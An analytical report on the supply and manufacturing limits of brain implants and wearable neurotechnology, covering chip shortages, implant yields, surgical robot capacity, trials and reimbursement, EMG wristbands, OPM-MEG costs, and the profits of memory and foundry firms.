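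The accounts of GE HealthCare, a large maker of scanners, show higher costs but no sign of a halt in production. In April it cut its profit forecast because it expected memory, oil and freight to add about $250 million to its costs in 2026, Pandey (2026) reported for Reuters. That is a little over 1% of its sales. Its third-quarter revenue rose by 7.2%, and it raised its forecast, according to secwatch.observer's *GE HealthCare Q3 revenue $5.5B (+7.2%), adjusted EPS $1.34 (+25.1%)* (2026). A company this large can outbid others for scarce chips, so its results are weak evidence about small manufacturers, which could be waiting for parts without announcing it.

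The chip shortage of 2021 did more documented harm than the one in 2026. Becker's Hospital Review reports that waits for parts rose from three months to 15. In a survey by AdvaMed and the consultancy Deloitte, every company reported some disruption, with delays of two weeks to more than a year. The 2021 shortage affected many kinds of chips, while the 2026 shortage mainly affects memory.

Medical companies may not yet have felt the full effect of the memory shortage, because some are still using memory they bought earlier. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules, expects the most severe period to last until mid-2027 and thinks supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). A company that starts to replace a chip now may need much of that time to test the new one and get it approved.

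Brain implants themselves are less exposed to memory chip shortages than most medical equipment, because they need little memory and designers can usually build it into the main chip. But the wearable computers, chargers and surgical robots used with them need ordinary memory chips, so a shortage could delay an implant programme even when the implants are ready.

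## Manufacturing and implanting devices at scale

About 150 people had a long-term implanted BCI in late 2026, and one 200 mm wafer yields roughly that many working BISC chips. To treat thousands of people a year, companies would need better production lines, more surgical teams and someone to pay for the operations. But most companies were still running small trials, which need only a few dozen devices.

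### How many people have implants

| Maker | People with long-term implants | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Blackrock Neurotech | About 50 | University trials since 2004, including BrainGate |
| Neuracle | At least 32 | Trial patients, not counting any sales since approval |
| Neuralink | Over 30 | Since January 2024 |
| Synchron | 10 | First-generation device only |
| Paradromics | At least 1 | Human trials began in 2026 |

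Neuralink announced its figure itself, and Silverman reported it in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Synchron's figure comes from 虎嗅网's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026). Blackrock's figure is approximate.

Researchers at the University of Houston counted 67 people in BCI trials up to the end of 2023. Adding Neuralink's patients and most of Neuracle's brings the total to about 130, and smaller programmes probably account for another 10 to 30. These figures exclude dozens of people who briefly had Precision Neuroscience's array on their brain, usually during surgery for another condition. The FDA cleared that array in 2025 for up to 30 days' use.

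Older implants show how long growth can take.

| Implant | People | First implanted | First US approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant | Over 1 million | 1961 | 1984 |
| Deep brain stimulator | About 200,000 | 1987 | 1997 |
| Long-term BCI | About 150 | Late 1990s | None yet |

Cochlear implants reached a million users about 38 years after their first US approval. If the number of people with BCIs doubled every year, it would pass 100,000 in a little over nine years.

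### How an implant is made

Thin-film electrodes start as liquid polyimide, which a machine spreads over a wafer and bakes into a film a few micrometres thick. Technicians coat the film with metal, pattern the metal into wires and electrodes by lithography, and add a second layer of polyimide. They then etch openings above the electrodes, cut the film into threads and peel the threads off the wafer. The process requires a cleanroom but no EUV lithography machines.

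An assembly machine then joins the wires to the chip. A device that wires 1,024 electrodes directly to its chip needs 1,024 good joints. If each joint succeeds 99.9% of the time, 36% of devices have no bad joints. At 99.99%, 90% of devices have none. A manufacturer can also accept a few dead channels if its specification allows for them.

Next, a laser welds the case shut, and technicians test the seals for leaks with helium. They usually cannot reopen a welded case, so they scrap any device that leaks. They also test the battery, the radio and every channel.

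Most manufacturers sterilise implants with ethylene oxide gas, because steam can damage batteries and radiation can damage chips. The gas is toxic, so the implants have to air out afterwards, which can take days. Manufacturers have to show that the chance of a microbe surviving on a device is no more than one in a million.

The overall yield is the product of every step's yield. The yields in this example are illustrative because BCI companies do not publish theirs.

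| Step | Devices that pass | Devices entering the step per 1,000 finished |
|---|---|---|
| Thin-film electrodes | 80% | 1,622 |
| Chip attachment | 90% | 1,297 |
| Sealing | 95% | 1,168 |
| Testing | 92% | 1,109 |
| Sterilisation and packing | 98% | 1,020 |

No step loses more than a fifth of the devices, but only 62% get through all of them. Late failures cost the most, because the manufacturer has already paid for everything inside the case.

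Even with these losses, large-scale production would not need a large factory. If one wafer holds the electrodes for 25 devices, 100,000 finished implants a year would take about 6,500 wafers, or 125 a week. If each implant took ten hours of skilled work, the factory would need about 560 people working 1,800 hours a year.

Expanding production is harder while the design is still changing. A pivotal trial, the large study that a regulator relies on for approval, has to test essentially the device that the company will sell. If the company later changes the chip or automates a manual step, it may have to prove that the device is still safe. A company may therefore have to rebuild a production line that it built early, but if it waits to build one, it may have little capacity when the device is approved.

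### How companies have secured capacity

Outside manufacturers give small medical orders low priority, and a company that is still improving its electrodes may wait months for each new version. In 2023, Precision Neuroscience bought a plant near Dallas that makes its thin-film arrays. In 2024, Synchron bought a stake in Acquandas, a German company that makes thin films of nitinol, the springy metal alloy in Synchron's stent.

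According to *Neuralink Supply Chain 2026* (Kennedy, 2026), Neuralink makes its own threads, implants and surgical robots at sites in California and Texas. Company filings describe an $8.2 million project to convert about 3,500 m² in Austin into offices and manufacturing space, after earlier plans for a site three times as large. The $8.2 million is a small sum for a company that investors value at tens of billions of dollars.

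Neuralink buys its chips from other companies. Kennedy reports that TSMC made the first three generations and that Samsung is developing the fourth on a 4-nanometre process. Samsung began making pilot wafers in May 2026 and could start mass production in the second half of 2027 if tests go well. Kennedy attributes the switch partly to AI and phone companies taking up capacity on TSMC's advanced production lines, which is plausible, though Neuralink has not confirmed it. Unlike BISC's chip, an implant chip made on a 4-nanometre process competes with phone chips and AI accelerators for manufacturing capacity.

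### Neuralink's plan for 2026

On 31 December 2025, Neuralink co-founder Elon Musk wrote on X that the company would start "high-volume production" in 2026 and move to almost entirely automated surgery. He said the threads would go through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, without surgeons having to remove part of it.

Musk had promised high volume for 2026. Neuralink had implanted devices in about 20 people by January of that year and "30+" by late November, a rate of roughly one or two operations a month.

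It is unclear whether high-volume production had started by early December. In September, 中财网's *Neuralink临床突破加速 人机协同产业化提速* (2026) reported that Neuralink planned to start its high-output line at the end of the year, which would just meet Musk's schedule. On 2 December the company's president, DJ Seo, advertised for a head of manufacturing, according to the trade site run by zhangguanghua (2026). The advertisement does not settle the question, because a company can also hire a manager for a line that is already running. But Neuralink had no approved product to sell, and a few dozen trial patients could not have used a large output.

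Neuralink has made its robot faster. 中财网 gives an insertion time of 1.5 seconds, apparently per thread, compared with about 17 seconds for the earlier robot. At that rate, inserting 64 threads would take under two minutes instead of 18. The rest of the operation takes much longer. In Neuralink's first operation, described in Vance's *The Merge*, a surgeon removed a circle of skull before the robot could start. In Silverman's account from November 2026, the robot still inserts only the threads. Neuralink has not published evidence of a nearly automated operation.

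Neuralink's second product, Blindsight, would stimulate the visual cortex to give blind people basic vision. In November, Musk said it was ready from an engineering standpoint and was waiting for regulators (Edwards, 2026, *Elon Musk says Neuralink's Blindsight device is ready to restore sight*). On 3 December, he said the first human implant was coming soon, but zhangguanghua notes that Neuralink had not registered any trial for restoring vision.

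### How many operations a robot can do

A robot that does four operations a day for 250 days a year does

4 × 250 = 1,000 operations a year

so 100,000 implants a year need 100 robots. With half an hour of cleaning after each operation, a ten-hour day allows two hours per patient. Fewer operations per day mean more robots.

| Operations per robot per day | Robots for 100,000 implants a year |
|---|---|
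| 4 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 |
| 1 | 400 |

Each robot also needs an operating theatre and a team. If each team has a surgeon, an anaesthetist, two nurses and a technician, 100 theatres need 500 people every working day, plus cover for holidays and illness.

Replacements would eventually double the work. If implants last ten years and every patient wants a new one, a programme that adds 100,000 patients a year will also replace 100,000 implants a year from its eleventh year. It will then need 200 robots. Removing old threads could also take longer than inserting new ones.

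Neuralink's own targets are lower. In plans it showed investors in 2025, it aimed for 2,000 operations in 2029, 10,000 in 2030 and 20,000 in 2031. If each robot performs 1,000 operations a year, Neuralink would need two robots in 2029, ten in 2030 and twenty in 2031.

### Open surgery, robots and blood vessels

Each way of placing a BCI makes different demands on specialists. The hours below are rough assumptions, as is the 1,000 hours a year that each specialist spends on these operations.

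| Method | Specialist's time per implant | Specialists for 100,000 implants a year |
|---|---|---|
| Open surgery by hand | 4 hours | 400 neurosurgeons |
| Surgeon opens the skull, robot inserts threads | 2 hours | 200 neurosurgeons |
| Nearly automated operation | 30 minutes | 50 neurosurgeons |
| Delivery through a blood vessel | 2 hours | 200 catheter specialists |

The United States has fewer than 4,000 practising neurosurgeons, and most are already busy. Open surgery on this scale would occupy more than a tenth of them. Automating the slow parts of the operation, such as opening and closing the skull, would help most, since the robot already inserts threads quickly.

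Doctors insert Synchron's device through the jugular vein, using X-ray images to guide a catheter. Many hospitals already have the equipment to remove blood clots from the brain this way, so the procedure does not require a new kind of robot. But a lead has to connect the electrodes to the transmitter in the patient's chest.

That lead has become Synchron's main problem. In June 2026, *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (Tech Times) reported that the company was preparing a pivotal trial that year, funded by a $200 million investment. On 12 November, Synchron paused enrolment in its trial of the second-generation device in the United States, Australia and Canada because of the lead's performance, 虎嗅网 reports. Synchron had found no safety problem, and the FDA had not ordered the pause. The company cut staff and expanded its engineering team in San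 Diego.

### Trials and approvals

On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the FDA had approved LINK, which the company calls the first American pivotal trial of an implanted BCI. The trial will test the N1 implant in people severely paralysed by ALS. Neuralink has opened enrolment and expects to add more American sites but has not said how many people it will recruit, according to *Neuralink Wins FDA Approval for First US Pivotal Brain-Implant Trial* (Faisal, 2026).

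Trials can start slowly even after regulators approve them. Synchron made its first American implant in July 2022, almost a year after the FDA permitted its first American trial. Neuralink should move faster because it already has hospitals and trained teams.

The LINK trial will follow participants for 24 months, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). If everyone is enrolled by the end of 2027 and the FDA accepts 12-month results, Neuralink could apply in early 2029 and get approval around the end of that year. If the FDA wants the full 24 months, approval would come around the end of 2030. Neuralink's 2029 target, reported by 中财网, is therefore possible but leaves no room for delay. Most people with ALS die within two to five years of diagnosis, so Neuralink may need extra participants to have enough left at the end of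 the trial.

Trials have to be large because small ones can easily miss rare complications. If none of n patients has a particular complication, its true rate could still be as high as about

3 ÷ n

with 95% confidence. 中财网 reports no serious device-related adverse events in about 21 of Neuralink's patients. That is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as 14%. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, Neuralink would need 300 patients without such an event.

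Other American companies are at an earlier stage. Paradromics reported in September that its first participant had used its implant to speak through a computer in real time. Participants had to live within a four-hour drive of a trial site until October, when the FDA let Paradromics recruit from the whole country through three medical centres. That will make suitable patients easier to find, but some severely disabled people will have to travel long distances.

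China approved Neuracle's NEO in March 2026, after a trial with 32 patients. NEO has eight electrodes that rest on the dura, so nothing penetrates the brain. People with spinal cord injuries in the neck use it with an air-powered glove to grasp objects. The low surgical risk and narrow purpose made it easier to approve than an implant like the N1, and government support for the industry also helped. The approval does not cover typing, speech or computer control, so it is weak evidence of how soon China will approve those uses.

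### Payment and follow-up

Even after regulators approve an implant for sale, most patients can get it only if an insurer covers it. In the United States, the insurer must agree to cover the implant and set a payment. Medicare, the public insurance programme, often takes years to make a national coverage decision. In 2024 it introduced a faster process for certain new devices but planned to accept only about five a year. ALS is a favourable starting point because people with ALS can join Medicare as soon as they receive disability benefits, without the usual two-year wait.

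China began setting up payment for BCIs before it had approved one. In March 2025 its national health insurer created billing categories for implanting and removing BCIs, and the province of Hubei set the implantation fee at 6,552 yuan, about $900. The fee covers the surgeons' work but not the implant, which is likely to cost far more.

中财网 cites an analysts' estimate that the American market could be worth $44.6 billion at $50,000 an operation, which implies about 890,000 operations. The United States has roughly 30,000 people with ALS and 300,000 with spinal cord injuries, many of whom can still use their hands. The market could reach that size only if BCIs also treated blindness and other common conditions. One possible route is a device that does several jobs. Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* describes a stroke patient who controlled a computer with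 an implant that CorTec had designed to aid recovery of movement, though this is a single case so far.

Each operation also commits the company to years of support. If it implants 1,000 people a year and devices last ten years, it will eventually have 10,000 patients who need software updates, repairs and check-ups. Second Sight could not keep up this support. It stopped making its retinal implant for blindness in 2019, leaving about 350 recipients with hardware that nobody would repair. Hospitals and insurers may reasonably want proof that a young BCI company can survive for a decade.

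### Is production or clinical proof the tighter limit?

Kennedy argues that operating time, scar tissue and regulation limit Neuralink more than its supply of parts. 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026) also says that large-scale use depends on fuller evidence of safety, stability and effectiveness. The numbers for 2026 fit the argument about regulation and evidence, but not the one about operating time. One robot doing one operation a week could have treated 50 people that year, well above Neuralink's likely total, so neither robots nor surgeons were the limit. Operating time could become one if Neuralink grows to thousands of operations a year.

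Neuralink's waiting list is long enough to fill its trials, but it is much weaker evidence of how many people would choose brain surgery, qualify for it and have an insurer willing to pay. The list has passed 10,000 people, according to zhangguanghua's site, but people can join without paying or proving that they are eligible. Ten robots could treat them all in a year, and the operations would cost $500 million at $50,000 each.

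For two types of approved implant, manufacturers could have made more devices than doctors and patients asked for. NeuroPace's implant sits in the skull, records brain activity and stimulates the brain to stop epileptic seizures. The FDA approved it in 2013 and American insurers pay for it, yet only about 5,000 people received one in the first ten years. Fewer than one in ten American adults who could benefit from a cochlear implant have one, although the largest manufacturer alone sells about 50,000 a year.

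Production still matters, because a trial can prove that a device lasts only if the company can build it well. A problem with Synchron's lead stopped a clinical trial, and most of the threads in Neuralink's first patient moved out of place. Both were reliability problems, which a larger factory would not have solved.

Neuralink's target of 20,000 operations in 2031 would take twenty robots and, at the yields in the earlier example, about 1,300 wafers of electrodes. Both are feasible. But Neuralink would also have to treat 40 times as many people a year as NeuroPace averaged in its first decade, and do so within two years of approval. Even a few thousand operations in 2031 would be unusually fast growth for a brain implant.

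## Wearable neurotechnology

Wearable devices avoid the slowest steps in making a brain implant. They need no surgeon, no sealed titanium case and no evidence that their materials will survive ten years in body fluid. Heat is also less of a problem because the air carries it away. A magnetic sensor worn on the head can give off 700 mW, ten times Sen and colleagues' ceiling for a whole implant.

The drawback of recording from the scalp is a weaker, more blurred signal. An electrode inside the brain can pick out single neurons within about 0.1 mm, while one on the scalp is more than a centimetre from the nearest neurons and detects only the combined activity of very large groups.

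### Four kinds of wearable sensor

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. The skull conducts electricity poorly, so the brain's currents spread out before they reach the electrodes. *The dual future of OPM-MEG* (Qin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains that magnetic fields pass through the skull almost unchanged. Optically pumped magnetometers (OPMs) measure these fields, so they give a sharper picture than EEG.

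Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the scalp and measures how much comes back, which depends on the oxygen in the blood. The light reaches only the outer layer of the brain, and hair blocks some of it. Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles, so an EMG wristband detects the brain's commands after they have travelled down the arm.

| Device | What it measures | Speed as an input device | Finest detail in the brain | Main limit on numbers |
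|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG headset | Voltage from large groups of neurons | 100–300 bits per minute | 1–2 cm | Set-up time and few everyday uses |
| EMG wristband | Voltage from muscles | 528 bits per minute | Does not record the brain | Supply of the glasses sold with it |
| fNIRS cap | Blood oxygen near the brain's surface | About 2 bits per minute | 1–3 cm | Few uses for such a slow signal |
| OPM helmet | Magnetic fields from neurons | Early experiments only | 2–5 mm | Sensor prices and shielding |

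The EEG and EMG speeds come from *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025). The EMG speed is for handwriting at 20.9 words per minute, converted at about 25 bits per word. By the same conversion, the EEG speeds correspond to 4–12 words per minute. The levels of detail for EEG and fNIRS are rough typical values.

The fNIRS speed is an estimate. Blood flow takes about five seconds to respond fully to brain activity, so suppose a device needs ten seconds to tell two thoughts apart and is right 80% of the time. If p is the accuracy, each answer carries

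1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p) = 0.28 bits

and six answers a minute carry about 1.7 bits. Better electronics would help little, because the blood would still respond slowly.

### Meta's research on muscle signals

Muscles amplify the signals that a wristband records. One motor neuron makes many muscle fibres fire together, and the fibres lie close to the skin. Because the band relies on muscle activity, it can't replace an implant for someone whose brain can no longer activate the forearm muscles.

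The research band that Kaifosh and Reardon's team built at Meta has 48 metal pins, which form 16 channels. Each channel takes 2,000 samples per second. At 12 bits per sample, the band would send 384,000 bits per second, which Bluetooth can carry using about 4 mW.

Decoding the signals is harder than recording them, because the same gesture produces different signals in different people, and the signals change when someone removes the band and puts it back on. The team trained a separate model for each of 100 people. For 98 of them, that model worked better than any model trained on someone else. The team also found no clusters of similar people, so Meta could not solve the problem with a few standard models.

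Meta therefore recorded far more people, from 162 to 6,627 depending on the task. Participants followed prompts on a laptop to steer a cursor with the wrist, make gestures such as pinches and thumb swipes, or write with an imaginary pen. Models trained on these recordings correctly identified more than 90% of gestures and handwritten characters from people whose recordings were not used in training.

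More participants made the models better, but with diminishing returns. For the largest handwriting model, the share of wrong characters roughly follows

error = 2.1% + 26.1% × N^(−0.36)

where N is the number of participants in hundreds. With 6,527 people the error is 7.9%, and with ten times as many it would be 4.6%. Twenty minutes of recordings from the user cut the error of a similar model by 16%. According to the formula, Meta would have to record about 6,500 more people to achieve the same improvement.

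The team then tested the models live on people who had little or no experience with such a band.

| Task | People tested | Wristband | Ordinary device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a cursor to a target | 17 | 1.51 seconds | 0.68 seconds with a trackpad |
| Steer through a grid with gestures | 24 | 0.88 gestures per second | 1.45 per second with a game controller |
| Write text | 20 | 20.9 words per minute | 36 with a phone keyboard |

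All participants completed every trial, though some needed coaching. The band was slower than ordinary devices at all three tasks, so it is most useful when no keyboard or trackpad is available. Meta's own researchers ran these tests with a research version of the band, and the company's product may perform differently.

### What limited sales of the wristband

Meta began selling a version of the band in the United States on 30 September 2025, in a $799 package with the Ray-Ban Display, glasses with a small display in the right lens. In January 2026 the company paused its planned launch in Canada, France, Italy and the UK, citing "extremely limited inventory" and strong demand, with waiting lists that ran well into the year (Meta, *CES 2026*, 2026). Sales outside the United States were due to start on 13 October 2026 (Henderson, *Meta Ray-Ban Display finally coming to the UK and Europe*,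 2026).

The glasses are a more likely cause of the shortage than the wristband. Their right lens contains a waveguide, a piece of glass whose tiny internal mirrors direct light from a projector to the eye. iFixit's *There’s Groundbreaking Waveguide Tech Inside Meta’s $800 AR Glasses* describes how a manufacturer makes one by stacking layers of coated glass, sawing through them diagonally with a diamond wire and grinding the result very precisely. iFixit thinks the German company Schott almost certainly makes the waveguides with its partner Lumus. Schott announced just before the launch that it was the first company able to make this type in volume.

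Meta also ordered cautiously. Display Daily's *Meta’s Ray‑Ban Display Glasses Turn Near‑Eye From Experiment to Supply‑Constrained Business* reports, citing TrendForce, that Meta first ordered about 80,000 waveguides and raised this to about 150,000 within six months of the launch. Meta aimed to ship 500,000 pairs over roughly two years. The research firm Omdia estimates that it shipped 84,000 pairs in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global AI glasses shipments surge in 2025 as Meta dominates market* (2026). This is close to the first order, which suggests that Meta shipped nearly every pair it had waveguides for.

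Demand could become the limit once Meta has enough waveguides. *I've used Meta Ray-Ban Display for a year, and I like them* (Sutrich, 2026) praises the hardware but reports that there is too little to do with it. Meta could reach more people by selling the band for use with phones and computers, which would require no waveguides.

### How a heated vapour replaces liquid helium

The brain's magnetic fields measure a few hundred femtotesla (fT), less than a hundred-millionth of the Earth's field. Conventional magnetoencephalography (MEG) machines detect them with superconducting sensors, which need liquid helium. An OPM uses a small glass cell of rubidium vapour instead:

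1. A heater warms the cell to about 150 °C, which turns enough rubidium into vapour.
2. Circularly polarised laser light lines up the atoms, each of which behaves like a tiny spinning magnet. Atoms that are lined up absorb less of the light, so the vapour becomes more transparent.
3. A magnetic field from the brain turns the atoms out of line, and they absorb more light.
4. A light detector measures the change, which shows how strong the field is.

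None of these parts is a superconductor, so nothing has to be cold. Insulation also keeps the outside of the sensor comfortable to touch.

OPMs are noisier than superconducting sensors, at around 10 fT/√Hz (the unit for sensor noise) compared with 2–4. They partly make up for this by sitting closer to the brain. Suppose the active neurons are 15 mm below the scalp. The centre of an OPM's vapour cell can be 6.5 mm above the scalp, while a superconducting sensor is about 20 mm above it because of its insulation. If the field falls with the square of the distance, the OPM's signal is

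(35 ÷ 21.5)² = about 2.7 times as strong

which nearly cancels its threefold disadvantage in noise. Children benefit more, because their heads fit loosely inside the rigid adult-sized helmets of older machines.

### Why the sensor needs a shielded room

Collisions between the rubidium atoms normally knock their spins out of step. Each atom in the hot vapour collides roughly 100,000 times a second. In the Earth's field of about 50,000 nanotesla (nT), the spins turn up to 350,000 times a second, so they turn several times between collisions and soon fall out of step. At 5 nT they turn at most 35 times a second, so thousands of collisions happen during each turn and their effects average out. The resulting high sensitivity disappears above a few nT, according to *Opportunities for Quantum Sensing in Epilepsy Diagnostics*.

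In *Zero-Field Vector Magnetometer*, the American manufacturer QuSpin specifies a background field of about 50 nT or less for its sensor, which has small coils that cancel what remains. The room therefore has to weaken the Earth's field about a thousandfold. It also has to block the changing fields of cars, lifts and power cables, which can easily drown out the brain's own field. Builders line the walls with mu-metal, an alloy of about 80% nickel that draws magnetic fields into itself and around the people inside.

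Movement makes the requirement stricter. If 50 nT remains in the room and the wearer's head turns by 10°, the field along a sensor can change by

50 nT × sin 10° = 8.7 nT

which is outside QuSpin's measuring range of ±5 nT. Laboratories that let people move therefore add large coils to cancel more of the remaining field. An OPM helmet is wearable, but only inside a specially equipped room.

### The cost and supply of OPM systems

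The prices of the sensors and the magnetically shielded room give a rough price for a whole system. QuSpin charges $10,000 per sensor for orders of one to three and $7,700 per sensor for orders of 16 to 32. QuSpin's *A small low cost magnetically shielded room* puts a traditional room at about $1 million and a booth measuring 1.3 by 1.3 by 2 metres at about $150,000.

| | Smaller system | Larger system |
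|---|---|---|
| Sensors at $7,700 each | 64 for $493,000 | 128 for $986,000 |
| Shielded room | $150,000 | $1 million |
| Total | About $640,000 | About $2 million |

The room prices are at least two years old, and the totals leave out installation. Buyers who place large orders may also get a bigger discount on sensors.

QuSpin and FieldLine in the United States and MAG4Health in France sell OPM sensors, and Chinese companies make them too. There are fewer sensor suppliers than brands, because companies that sell complete systems can use the same supplier. Cerca, for example, installed a helmet with 32 QuSpin sensors in Toronto, according to Magnetics Magazine's *Optically Pumped Magnetometers from QuSpin Guide Drones & Brain Imaging*.

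MAG4Health's sensors use helium gas, which needs no heating and stays sealed in the cell, so hospitals do not have to refill it. The company says they work in existing shielded rooms without extra coils. However, their noise is typically 30 fT/√Hz, about three times that of a rubidium sensor.

Laboratories can save money with a smaller magnetic shield and fewer sensors. In *Neuromagnetism “On the Cheap”*, Bailey, Knox and Bardouille (2026) tested 12 people in a mu-metal cylinder about two metres long, with 13 sensors over one side of the head and three more to measure background noise. The system detected the brain's response to electrical stimulation of the wrist and located it in the expected area. But the signal was much weaker relative to noise than in the best systems, and this response is one of the easiest to detect.

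Nickel is not scarce enough to limit OPMs. Judging by its dimensions, the cylinder contains roughly 200 kg of mu-metal, of which 160 kg is nickel. Ten thousand cylinders would need 1,600 tonnes of nickel, less than 0.05% of the world's yearly mine output. Making the shield is harder than obtaining the nickel, because bending or welding mu-metal damages its magnetic properties, and the manufacturer must heat it again in a special furnace to restore them. Installation is also slow. Stanford's system took years of preparation and months of installation and testing, according to the university's *A brain-imaging ‘Goldilocks’*.

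Qin and colleagues consider epilepsy the most promising near-term medical use of OPMs, because surgeons already use conventional MEG to find where seizures start. OPMs have largely matched the results of conventional MEG, but studies have not yet shown that using them changes treatment decisions. Until studies show this, many hospitals will find it hard to justify the cost.

### Exposure to electronics shortages

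Display glasses are the wearables most exposed to the memory shortage. iFixit found 2 GB of RAM and 32 GB of flash storage in the Ray-Ban Display. If the RAM cost $6 before prices tripled in 2026, the increase would add $12 per pair, or 1.5% of the $799 price. Small manufacturers may have more trouble finding memory to buy than paying the higher price.

The wristband can work with much less. The largest handwriting model has 60 million weights, which take up 60 MB at one byte each. A phone or the glasses can run it. EEG headbands and fNIRS caps can also send their data to a phone, and none of these devices needs a display. Batteries are a small problem for all of them. The glasses' battery holds 0.96 watt-hours, so a million of these batteries hold 960 kWh, about as much as 16 electric car batteries.

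Meta's postponed international launch of the Ray-Ban Display is the clearest case of a maker reporting a delay. Eyewear Intelligence's *Meta pauses international Ray-Ban Display launch amid AR supply-chain crunch* links the delay to waveguides and memory chips, but Meta's announcement did not mention memory. Shipments of Meta's Quest headsets, which are not neurotechnology but use similar parts, fell 42.3% in 2025. Ubrani and Llamas (2026), analysts at IDC, attribute this to supply problems and weaker demand.

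The evidence on prices is mixed. The average price of AI glasses rose in the second half of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Smart Glasses Shipments Grew 139 Percent YoY in H2 2025* (2026), but new models such as the $799 Ray-Ban Display would raise the average even if no company raised its prices. Meta has since introduced cheaper glasses. Counterpoint Research found that sales of glasses without displays kept growing strongly in early 2026 despite higher memory prices (*Intelligent eyewear up YoY driven by demand Q1 2026*). *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (Horne, 2026) reports that, as of September, Counterpoint still expected component costs to be a problem.

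### Which devices could reach millions of people

EMG wristbands could reach millions of users with existing factories. They use much the same parts as fitness bands, and electronics companies already make well over 100 million watches and bands a year. The training recordings are a one-time cost. Even at $500 per participant, recording 6,627 people would cost $3.3 million, or $3.30 per band if Meta sold a million.

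Glasses with displays will take longer. Companies shipped 8.7 million AI glasses in 2025, but only 730,000 had displays, according to Omdia. Bloomberg's *Meta Seeks Doubling of Ray-Ban AI-Glasses Output on Demand* (2026) reported talks about raising capacity to at least 20 million pairs a year by the end of 2026. The extra capacity would not produce millions of Ray-Ban Displays unless the supply of waveguides also grew.

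Factories could also make millions of EEG headbands, which need little more than electrodes, amplifiers, a battery and a radio. Simple fNIRS devices use light sources and detectors similar to those in smartwatches. Consumer EEG headbands have been on sale for well over a decade without becoming a mass product, so demand is more likely than supply to limit their numbers. To sell widely, a headband would have to do something people want every day, such as improving their sleep, better than a watch does.

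Millions of people could not own OPM systems, because each owner would need a shielded space and sensors that cost more than a house in many places. Hospitals could still use OPMs to scan millions of people. If each system scanned six patients a day for 250 days a year, a thousand systems could handle 1.5 million scans a year. They would need 64,000 sensors, costing about $640 million at the lower price, plus a thousand suitable sites and trained staff.

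## Which companies and countries gain

Shortages move money and influence to whoever controls the scarce input. In the third quarter of 2026, the memory maker SK hynix made an operating profit equal to 80% of its revenue. Meanwhile, phone makers, small cloud companies and some electricity customers paid more or went without.

A company can benefit from scarcity by charging more, choosing which customers to supply, reserving capacity before its rivals do, or cutting off a rival's supply. Governments have used this last power far more openly than companies have.

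### Charging more

The minimum rule shows how much the supplier of a scarce part could charge. Suppose an accelerator sells for $40,000, needs eight memory stacks and has $6,000 of other costs. If memory is the binding constraint, eight more stacks allow one more sale, so the designer would pay up to

($40,000 − $6,000) ÷ 8 = $4,250 per stack

At the HBM4 prices TrendForce expects for 2027, a 36 GB stack would cost about $860 to $1,580. Memory makers would therefore take part of the profit on each accelerator, with their share set by bargaining, and the designer would keep much of the profit.

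| Company | Main product | Operating margin, Q3 2025 | Operating margin, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Memory | 47% | 80% |
| Nvidia | Accelerators | 63% | 67% |
| TSMC | Logic chips and packaging | 51% | 59% |

SK hynix's revenue rose from 24.4 trillion won in the third quarter of 2025 (DIGITIMES, *SK hynix Announces 3Q25 Financial Results*) to 104.6 trillion won a year later (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Its costs rose only from about 13 trillion to about 21 trillion won. About 90% of the extra revenue became profit, so most of the growth must have come from higher prices.

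Market concentration does not explain these margins. SK hynix has two large rivals, while TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that current AI accelerators need. ASML has no rival in EUV machines, yet its gross margin in 2025 was about 53%, lower than TSMC's operating margin. TSMC and ASML depend on a few large customers, who might fund a competitor if prices rose too sharply. Memory is more standardised, and its price follows supply and demand more closely.

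TSMC's costs are also rising. Its gross margin fell slightly from the previous quarter because it shipped more 2-nanometre chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). TSMC expects its foreign factories to reduce margins for several years, 郑 reports.

Nvidia may be losing some of its profit to its suppliers. It expects its gross margin to fall from about 75% to 71–72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). On expected revenue of $130 billion, that would reduce gross profit by roughly $4 billion. More expensive memory is a likely cause, but early Rubin production could also have raised costs.

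Turbine makers have gained orders faster than profits. GE Vernova's orders rose 96% in a year to $29.3 billion, according to FinanzNachrichten's *GE Vernova* (2026). dpa-AFX's *GE Vernova Inc. Reveals Advance In Q3 Bottom Line* (2026) reports a net profit of $1.289 billion. If revenue was at least the $10.0 billion of the same quarter in 2025, the company's net margin was at most 13%, compared with 56% for Nvidia. Turbine makers deliver machines years after agreeing on the price, so much of the benefit of today's prices will come later.

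Most energy companies have gained much less. The IEA studied share prices and found no broad benefit from AI's electricity demand, because data centres are a small part of the energy market. However, the shares of turbine makers, electrical equipment makers and some nuclear companies became more closely linked to AI.

### Choosing whom to supply

TSMC cannot make enough N3 wafers for every customer, so it can favour those who matter most to its future. Chiam and colleagues call it a "kingmaker" because its allocation of these wafers affects which chip designers can grow. In 2026 it put AI companies ahead of phone and PC makers. AI chips bring in more revenue each and account for most of TSMC's growth.

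Memory makers rank their customers in a similar order. TrendForce's *Memory LTA Outlook* reported in March 2026 that North American cloud companies were getting memory ahead of Chinese companies and consumer brands. The three large manufacturers have also asked buyers to disclose their own customers and order volumes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron work to block memory hoarding*. These disclosures help prevent hoarding but could also show the manufacturers which buyers are desperate enough to pay more.

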